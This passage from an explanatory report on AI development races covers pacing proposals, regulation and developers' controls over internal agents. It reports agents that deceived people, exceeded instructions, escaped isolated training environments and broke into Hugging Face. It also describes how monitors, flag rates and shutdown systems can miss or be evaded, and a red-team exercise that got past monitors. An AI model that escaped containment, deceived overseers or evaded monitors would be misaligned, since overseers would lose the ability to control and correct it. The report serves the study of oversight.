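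If A had no rival, it would win at any level of safety, so it would choose 1. All the danger in the model therefore comes from rivalry. A's lead limits how many precautions it can take and still win, so a developer that is far ahead can be more careful than one that is barely ahead.

### More rivals, and what they know

The same paper gives formulas for the average risk when nobody knows in advance how capable the teams will be. The table applies them to capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

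| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In these cases, adding teams raises the risk and reducing enmity lowers it. A wide range of capability also generally lowers the risk, because skimping on safety gains a team little against a much more skilful rival. When capability varies much more widely than in these cases and each team knows only its own, adding teams can make the race safer, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win.

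Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know how capable any team is, including itself, expects a small cut in safety to improve its chance of winning only slightly. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. When all teams can see each other's capabilities, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. AI companies are closer to this last case because they publish benchmark scores and sell models that competitors can test, though each can keep its newest model hidden for a while.

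The percentages depend on the model's assumptions. The model describes a single race with one winner, whereas several AI developers make money at the same time and will compete again with next year's systems. In the model, each gain in safety also reduces speed by the same amount, but a method that stops an agent from deleting databases makes the agent easier to sell. The model is more useful for showing what makes a race dangerous than for estimating the danger.

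### When caution pays

Later models added ways for a careless developer to lose. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers go through many rounds, and a careful one pays an extra cost in each round and moves more slowly. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers also compete in rounds, splitting the market each time in proportion to their speed. But customers may discover that a developer is careless and refuse its products, in which case it earns nothing that round.

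Suppose two developers split a market worth 100 a round in proportion to their speed. Precautions cost 5, and a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. If both are careful, each earns 50 and keeps 45 after paying for precautions. If one turns careless, it earns 60 but loses all of it if discovered, so carelessness pays on average when the chance of discovery is below 25%. This leaves out any prize for finishing first, which would favour speed. Reputation can therefore keep developers careful when customers are likely to notice carelessness, as they are if an agent wipes their files. It is much harder for customers to see how a company uses agents in its own research.

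*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats responsible development as a problem of cooperation between companies and lists five conditions that favour cooperation. A table of invented payoffs shows how these conditions work. Each number is the payoff to one developer, whose rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
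|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

If two developers each get 4 when both hold back, 2 when both race, and 3 for racing or 0 for holding back when they choose differently, they are in a *coordination game*. Each does best by matching its rival, so they could settle on either racing or holding back. A developer that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects 4q from holding back and 3q + 2(1 − q) from racing, so holding back is better if q is more than two thirds. If racing against a rival that holds back gave 5 instead of 3, the game would be a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each developer does better to race whatever it expects its rival to do, although both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

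Four of the five conditions that Askell and colleagues list change a number in the table. The 4 rises if developers gain more from shared caution ("shared upside"), and the 2 falls if they lose more when everyone races ("shared downside"). Protecting a developer that holds back alone raises the 0 ("low exposure"), and making it less profitable to exploit a careful rival lowers the 3 ("low advantage"). The remaining condition, trust, raises q. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) changes the payoffs of the Armstrong model by having developers promise in advance to share very large profits, which makes losing the race less bad for a developer.

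### Telling the explanations apart

If profit alone explained what developers do, their spending would depend on customer demand and the returns on research, and a rival's behaviour would make little difference. They would also have no reason to ask for limits on everyone, except to keep newcomers out. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers might well ask for limits, but each would break them when it could do so undetected, and would treat a rival's restraint as a chance to get ahead. In a coordination game, a developer that could see a rival holding back would hold back too, even at some sacrifice, and would want better ways to monitor rivals. The most informative evidence is therefore what a company does after a competitor has visibly given something up.

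*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also made them less careful, while being ahead made them more careful. Their general appetite for risk mattered less than the state of the race. First-round choices predicted later ones, so a race that begins with unsafe development may continue that way.

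Players responded in kind to their opponents, as one would expect in a coordination game. Players who were ahead were more cautious, which fits Armstrong's model, where a leader can give up some of its lead to be safer. But these patterns came from exploratory analyses, and participants in an experiment don't have investors or a data centre to pay for.

### What the companies said in 2026

On July 28, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for help in slowing down (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the number of signatories later reached 1,171. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the government to back work with other countries on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It describes every company and country as being under intense pressure not to slow down alone.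 The signatories include senior figures such as Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not promise to do so. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge raises q in the coordination game. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

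OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry established shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, September 6, 2026).

Six days later Amodei himself called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, the essay came a few days after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in a recent incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies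 to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose that companies stop training models.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

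Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei warned that parts of the second would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals can agree to.

Rivals answered within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about the pace and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Musk also had a commercial reason to be friendly, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

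Critics suspected Amodei of looking after his own company. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said the plan would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A purely profit-seeking firm would ask for limits only if they helped it in this way. The essay alone isn't enough to rule out that motive, and what Anthropic gave up afterwards is better evidence of its motives.

### What the companies did

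Employee-level access for evaluators was the easiest promise to match, because it exposes a company to embarrassment but hardly slows it down. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. They are valuable mainly because they can tell outsiders, including competitors, whether a company is keeping its promises, which makes later, more demanding promises easier to believe.

Anthropic agreed to try a 14-day wait between developing a model and using it for AI research, and it delayed a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects of both steps with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, where he works. Keeping up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and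 the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week delay in pretraining, during which other research continued, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the quarter in which Amodei published his essay, and Google launched its four Gemini 4 models in five weeks that autumn. Karpf (2026) observed in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. But OpenAI had said in August, before the essay, that it would slow development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns, so fear of an incident can restrain a developer without any agreement.

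Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also reward caution, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that trying to lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by doing so Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one of them toward superintelligence. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate.

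On balance, the record of 2026 suggests that the leading companies' preferences fit the coordination game better than a pure race, since a firm in a pure race has little reason to delay its own training run. But they have given up little so far, and they still act as though q is below two thirds. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage, which implies that a company that slowed down alone would lose some. That is good evidence that rivalry, as well as profit, keeps the pace of development above what the companies' own leaders consider prudent. A harder test will be whether OpenAI or Google responds to Anthropic's waiting period with one of its own, but it is too soon to tell because Amodei published the second essay only on November 30.

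### How rules change the payoffs

A rule that binds every developer removes the main disadvantage of caution, which is losing ground to less careful competitors. It can also make carelessness easier to discover or more expensive. In the market example, carelessness lost its financial advantage once the chance of discovery reached 25%. When violations are harder to find, fines have to be very large. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, a careless developer expects to earn 54 a round, against 45 for a careful one, and a penalty has to reach 90, nearly the value of the whole market for a round, to remove the difference.

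State laws so far do more to uncover problems than to punish them. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. California protects employees who report such risks, but New York's act has no equivalent.

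New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November that fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. Being publicly found in violation may worry a developer more than the fine. Illinois has gone furthest on verification. In July, the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, though the audits don't start until 2028.

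The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported building data centres rapidly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month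 later.

In the coordination game, an accord like this can raise q, because each company will see whether the others have hired an auditor. It doesn't change the payoffs, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no penalty. Karpf makes a similar objection to Amodei's evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks listen to their supervisors because a government can punish banks that don't.

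Lawsuits can impose larger costs than these fines, though only after something has gone wrong. Tech Policy Press reported in October that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. That suit concerns harm to chatbot users and has little bearing on agents inside a company. In November, according to Claims Journal, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a more ambitious suit against five developers, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. A victory would bind all five, so none would lose ground to the others.

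Amodei wants new federal rules to leave existing liability law intact, so that a company could follow every rule and still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. He doesn't think liability is enough on its own, and Mowshowitz agrees. One reason is that, as described earlier, a company can't pay out more than it owns.

### Laws written for released products

Most of these rules are strictest when a company releases a model, but developers often use a new model for their own research before releasing it. Kwon and Casper note that companies also use versions internally that will comply with any request, because refusals hinder research.

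Laws in California and New York require a large developer to review its assessments of catastrophic risk before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". Anthropic's 30,000 simultaneous agents would surely count under any ordinary meaning of the word. Timing is a harder problem, because a model can go from an experiment to something the whole company relies on without anyone deciding to deploy it.

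Companies also change their internal systems faster than they report on them. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to more tools through February. By March the model may be able to do far more. If the company judged each change too small to matter, it had no duty to disclose any of them before the next quarterly summary. That summary contains the company's conclusions without the test data behind them, so an official can't check them independently.

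European law has a similar weakness. The EU's AI Act probably covers many internal systems, since it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But under the accompanying code of practice, developers owe regulators a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market, while for a model used only internally, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures. A US Senate bill would ban companies from deploying systems that don't comply, but it defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the company.

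Problems with released products are also easier to discover, because users complain and competitors run tests. A regulator can demand documents about an internal system only if it already suspects that the system exists. In the market example, this means the chance of discovery is low exactly where a developer gains most from speed. Rules that apply only to release could make this worse by encouraging a company to keep its strongest model internal for longer.

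Kwon and Casper discuss two ways a law could define which internal systems it covers. The first is by what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This targets the right systems but depends on what companies report about themselves. The second is by whether the total compute used to run a model exceeds a set threshold. Officials could measure this more easily, but it would sometimes catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

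Amodei's November proposals would more directly govern how developers use their models internally. He wants a risk assessment each time a developer starts to use a new leading model internally. He also suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Because the wait would apply to all leading developers, none would fall behind another by obeying it. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, though both estimates are very uncertain. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

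### The case against slowing

Slowing down can also harm people. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about what AI could cure, a great many more people will die for every year of delay.

How much delay is worthwhile depends on how large the danger is and how much of it the extra time removes. If a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 100 years of AI's benefits, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Somebody who accepts Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% could easily believe that a year of safety research would do that, but a reduction that large is impossible if the chance is only half a percent. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe could be permanent would consider it far worse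 than losing 100 years of benefits, and would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction.

The time gained by slowing down also helps little if nobody can use it. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, which left researchers little to study. He believes an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

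The most common objection to pacing is foreign competition. Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China, and two days after Amodei's essay he called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Amodei shares part of this worry and considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic had earlier made the same point about companies, saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

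By the formula from the two-team race, a leader can put its whole lead into safety without being overtaken. American companies could therefore slow down together by as much as their lead over China allows, and restricting the sale of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic supports, would lengthen that lead. So the objection is much weaker against a short slowdown by one country than against a long one.

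Lifland believes that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. He and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about whether a year or two is enough. Both want talks with China, and in September the White House took steps toward a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, though this would not limit how fast either country trains its models.

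## What control do developers keep over the AI systems they run?

A developer can stop one of its own models without a law or an agreement with its rivals. A model produces output only when chips run it, and the developer owns or rents those chips. The developer also meters every job, issues the credentials that its agents use, guards the weights, and can retrain or replace the model. These powers work whether or not the model's aims are good, so they are the best evidence for the view that the developer stays in charge.

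### What each power can stop

A developer can stop 10,000 copies of a model as easily as one if they all run through the same system. A stopped copy can do nothing, unlike an employee who walks out, who can still make plans and phone a competitor. But stopping a copy doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending emails, and a program it has started may keep running, since ordinary software doesn't need the model. The developer also can't stop copies on machines it doesn't control. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K2.6, for example, so its developer can't stop the copies that other people run.

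Developers count tokens because they sell them. They also count their own staff's use, which is how OpenAI knows that its median researcher uses more than $600 of inference a day. This metering makes large unauthorised uses of compute hard to hide. If 10,000 unauthorised copies joined the 30,000 agents running inside Anthropic, use would rise by a third, and people waiting for chips would ask what was using them. Thirty extra copies would add a tenth of one percent, which is probably less than the normal variation from hour to hour. Metering also doesn't show whether a job is doing what its owner intended.

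Developers can limit what an AI agent does by limiting its credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that authorize it to use a computer system. A developer can issue a credential that gives access to one database for one hour, and can revoke it sooner. An agent with read-only access can't delete the data, whatever its aims. But credentials don't prevent an agent from doing harm with the access it legitimately has, and research agents often need access to training code and computing clusters. Credentials also have to be managed well. At PocketOS, somebody had left a powerful one in an unrelated file.

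Guarding the weights prevents copies from running on machines that the developer can't switch off. The weights are easier to guard because the file is large. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the whole file would take more than nine days to leave the network, which gives the security team time to notice. This protects against theft by outsiders as well as by the model. It does nothing to control copies that the developer itself is running, which already have the weights and chips they need.

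A developer can also retrain or discard a model that behaves badly. After a research model got out of a restricted training environment in September 2026, OpenAI decided to start a new training run rather than resume that model's training, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Discarding a partly trained model is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that developers really have this power. But they can use it only on faults that somebody has found. Retraining may also teach a model to pass the test that revealed the fault, as Cotra feared, and a replacement trained by similar methods may have the same fault.

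### Would anyone buy an uncontrolled agent?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that companies will keep AI under control mainly because uncontrolled systems are poor products. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. Many safety researchers assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they try to give these systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep growing, but they would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful.

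They don't think people should approve every action. That gives up most of the benefit of automation, they write, so the human either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. Anthropic's later finding that users approve 97% of permission prompts fits this prediction well. Between approving everything and simply trusting the model, they see many other ways to keep control:

- audits before and during use;
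- monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong;
- circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a set limit;
- fail-safes, which put it into a safe state when something breaks;
- "least privilege", which means giving each agent only the access its task requires;
- designs that make actions reversible.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to push companies to adopt controls on AI systems, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faces lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these outcomes. However, four companies are a small sample, and the threat of losing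 a licence came from regulators rather than customers.

The essay relies on regulation as well as markets to keep companies from neglecting safety. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once competed by neglecting it, because customers and workers couldn't easily judge the danger and the companies didn't pay for most of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this kind of competition ends when regulation makes companies bear the cost. They also acknowledge that a very large company might cause a disaster before the market could punish it.

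Their argument is much stronger for the agents a developer sells than for the ones it uses in its own research. They believe AI's risks and benefits come mainly from deployment, not development. The public sees a robotaxi crash, but customers and regulators rarely see what a research agent does on a developer's own servers. The developer still has a financial reason to get rid of an agent that wastes its chips, but it has no such reason to get rid of one with a hidden aim as long as the agent's work is good.

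Narayanan and Kapoor worked on a paper, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Suppose two agents each get 95% of their tasks right. One always fails at the same kind of task, so its owner can give that work to somebody else, but the other fails at random, so its owner has to check everything. Buyers who look only at accuracy can't tell the two apart, so the market has little chance to reward the more controllable one.

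*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by oliviahelens, calls it "deeply wrong" to think that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs. It also objects to inferring that AI is like earlier technologies because its effects will arrive gradually, though it grants that the policy conclusions of the essay it answers may be right for other reasons. The second objection is a good one, because a slow rollout gives people time to build controls but doesn't guarantee that controls designed for ordinary machines will work on a system that can plan around them.

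In November 2026, OpenAI said that research hadn't advanced far enough for it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training, so it relied mainly on isolation and monitoring. This gives some support to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended relying on such controls, but their critics can answer that a company wouldn't need so many of them if it had already made the breakthrough.

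### A billion decisions and fifty cases a week

Anthropic says that in August 2026 it monitored over a billion decisions by its agents. Its software flagged under 0.002% of them, and people reviewed about 50 top-priority cases a week.

If about 30,000 agents were running throughout the month, each made a decision roughly every 80 seconds. At ten seconds each, checking a billion decisions would take people nearly 2.8 million hours, a month's work for more than 17,000 full-time reviewers, so software has to do almost all of the checking.

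At a billion decisions a month, a flag rate of 0.002% produces 20,000 flags. Fifty cases a week is about 220 a month. If each case came from a single flag, people gave top-priority review to about one flag in 90, or one decision in 4.5 million. One full-time reviewer could spend 48 minutes on each case, which is enough for a careful review and far longer than anyone spends on a permission prompt. Anthropic can therefore narrow a billion decisions down to a number of cases that people can read.

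Flag rates don't show how well the agents behave. A monitor flags few decisions when there are few problems to find, but also when it misses most of them. The invented numbers below give the same flag rate for very different situations.

| Per billion decisions | Few harmful decisions, good monitor | Many harmful decisions, poor monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share the monitor catches | 90% | 1% |
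| Harmful decisions flagged | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| False alarms | 11,000 | 10,000 |
| Total flags | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful decisions missed | 1,000 | 990,000 |

A fall in the flag rate is just as hard to interpret, since staff may have tried to reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive.

A company has to know what share of harmful decisions its monitor catches to tell the two columns apart. It can measure this by planting harmful decisions, as Anthropic did when it tested the auto mode classifier. OpenAI instead tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which a model had pursued misaligned actions. The new system caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. Both tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody already knew to look for.

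Counting flags per decision also makes them seem rarer than counting them per job. If a long job involves 1,000 decisions and flags fall at random, a rate of 0.002% per decision means a flag in about one job out of 50. A reviewer who looks at decisions one at a time can miss the purpose of a long job, because each step may look harmless. OpenAI changed its monitoring in July partly for this reason.

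### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). To stop a job, a monitor or a person sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests inference, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay occurs because this software briefly stores recent permissions instead of looking them up for every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

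The check happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a way of stopping into her own program. If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it, which would stop the agents. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public products have separate controls.

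OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, research models train in an environment with no internet connection, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of it. The controls are this strict partly because some research jobs are very large, such as the one in which 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, and partly because training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

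Once a model passes review and moves to internal deployment, it leaves this isolation and can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its staff's Slack messages. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It still monitors everything its most advanced models do at this stage, but it depends more on the models behaving well. This access also makes a model much more useful to the company, so the incentive to use it for real work leads OpenAI to give up its strongest barrier weeks or months before public release.

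OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any leading reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. For a training run, developers might claim that the model can't reach the internet, present the results of attempts to break out, and explain what they would do if the claim were false. The people who want to proceed would then have to show that the run is safe enough, instead of a worried colleague having to show that something is wrong. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

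Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, which comes to about $120 for every $600 of research inference. A developer short of chips could free up considerable compute by monitoring less, and outsiders would have trouble telling. OpenAI acknowledged that before the summer it had not monitored every training run that used tools, because it had concentrated on those it considered riskiest. By November it was monitoring all internal use involving tools.

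### What METR found inside four companies

These accounts come from the companies that own the systems. The broadest outside test of their control is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR asked whether internal agents could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps operating on its own without human knowledge or approval, and whether such a group could survive the company's attempts to find and stop it.

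METR organised the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which a rogue deployment would need.

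The evidence on motive is mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken an extreme action to gain long-term power. Cheating to complete an assignment is a form of misalignment that matters, but it falls short of the patient plan that Cotra imagined for Alex.

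METR assessed opportunity by looking at whether the companies' safeguards would stop a harmful attempt. The monitors had caught many real instances of bad behaviour, but their quality varied and they could be disabled or fooled. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model, and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his notes. The most advanced models of the time had to reason in words to do anything difficult, and monitors could read that reasoning, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for these models to get past them.

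This protection depends on the model's reasoning accurately reflecting its motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said in August that the reasoning does not always do so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

METR concluded that developers' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This is good evidence that a company that set out to stop its agents in early 2026 would have succeeded. It is much less reassuring about the period before a company suspects something, because until then the company has no reason to investigate or make a shutdown a high priority. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months,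 and developers have released stronger models since.

The assessment was voluntary, and METR acknowledges that this limited what it could report. Any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its confidential information, and METR would not have said so. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to removals because it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the result, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore can't tell whose monitors were weakest, which is what a customer or regulator would most want to know.

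The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR also reported that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. METR's later, heavily redacted assessment of research speed at Anthropic covered only that company and a different question, so it doesn't update the findings on rogue deployments. METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026.

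### Deciding when to stop

Being able to stop a job in 35 seconds helps only after someone has decided to stop it, and that decision can take much longer. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the job. If each of 10,000 agents takes an action every 80 seconds, together they take 450,000 actions in that hour and about 4,400 more in the 35 seconds it takes to stop them.

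Pausing agents when in doubt is sensible, but it is expensive if it happens often. Each agent in the Navier–Stokes run cost $45 an hour, and at that rate 10,000 agents do $450,000 of work an hour. If one alert in 100 is genuine, an hour's pause pays for itself only if a real incident would do more than $45 million of damage. If one in ten is genuine, the threshold falls to $4.5 million. A company therefore needs to know how often its alerts are right before it can decide how readily to stop its agents. Frequent false alarms may also make staff careless, as repeated prompts did to the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

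Companies face the same problem when deciding whether to pause a whole programme. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of developers' policies. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy committed it to pausing if a model reached a "Critical" level of danger, and that in August it paused part of its development over safety for the first time, stopping reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned run on hold. It had only preliminary evidence that its Astra model had reached the threshold. Carlsmith doubted that firms would give up a valuable system on suspicion. This case is evidence against his view, though the two-week pause was short and the company kept the model.

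The people who make these decisions also have to think about revenue. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. The same month that OpenAI paused, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies had much the same power to stop their models but disagreed about whether they needed to. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", so he evidently didn't regard misalignment alone as a reason to stop using them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that he wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable instead of "ad hoc decisions",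 and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

The September incident that led OpenAI to discard a model shows that developers may not use their power to stop a job even after an alert. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it manually.

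## What happened when developers' agents broke out of their limits in 2026?

The September escape was OpenAI's second in three months, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) notes. In the first, in July, agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The July escape was far larger, and Amodei cited it when he called for slower development.

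Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), both published on August 26. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist wrote the second after six days at OpenAI. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it.

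### What OpenAI asked the agents to do
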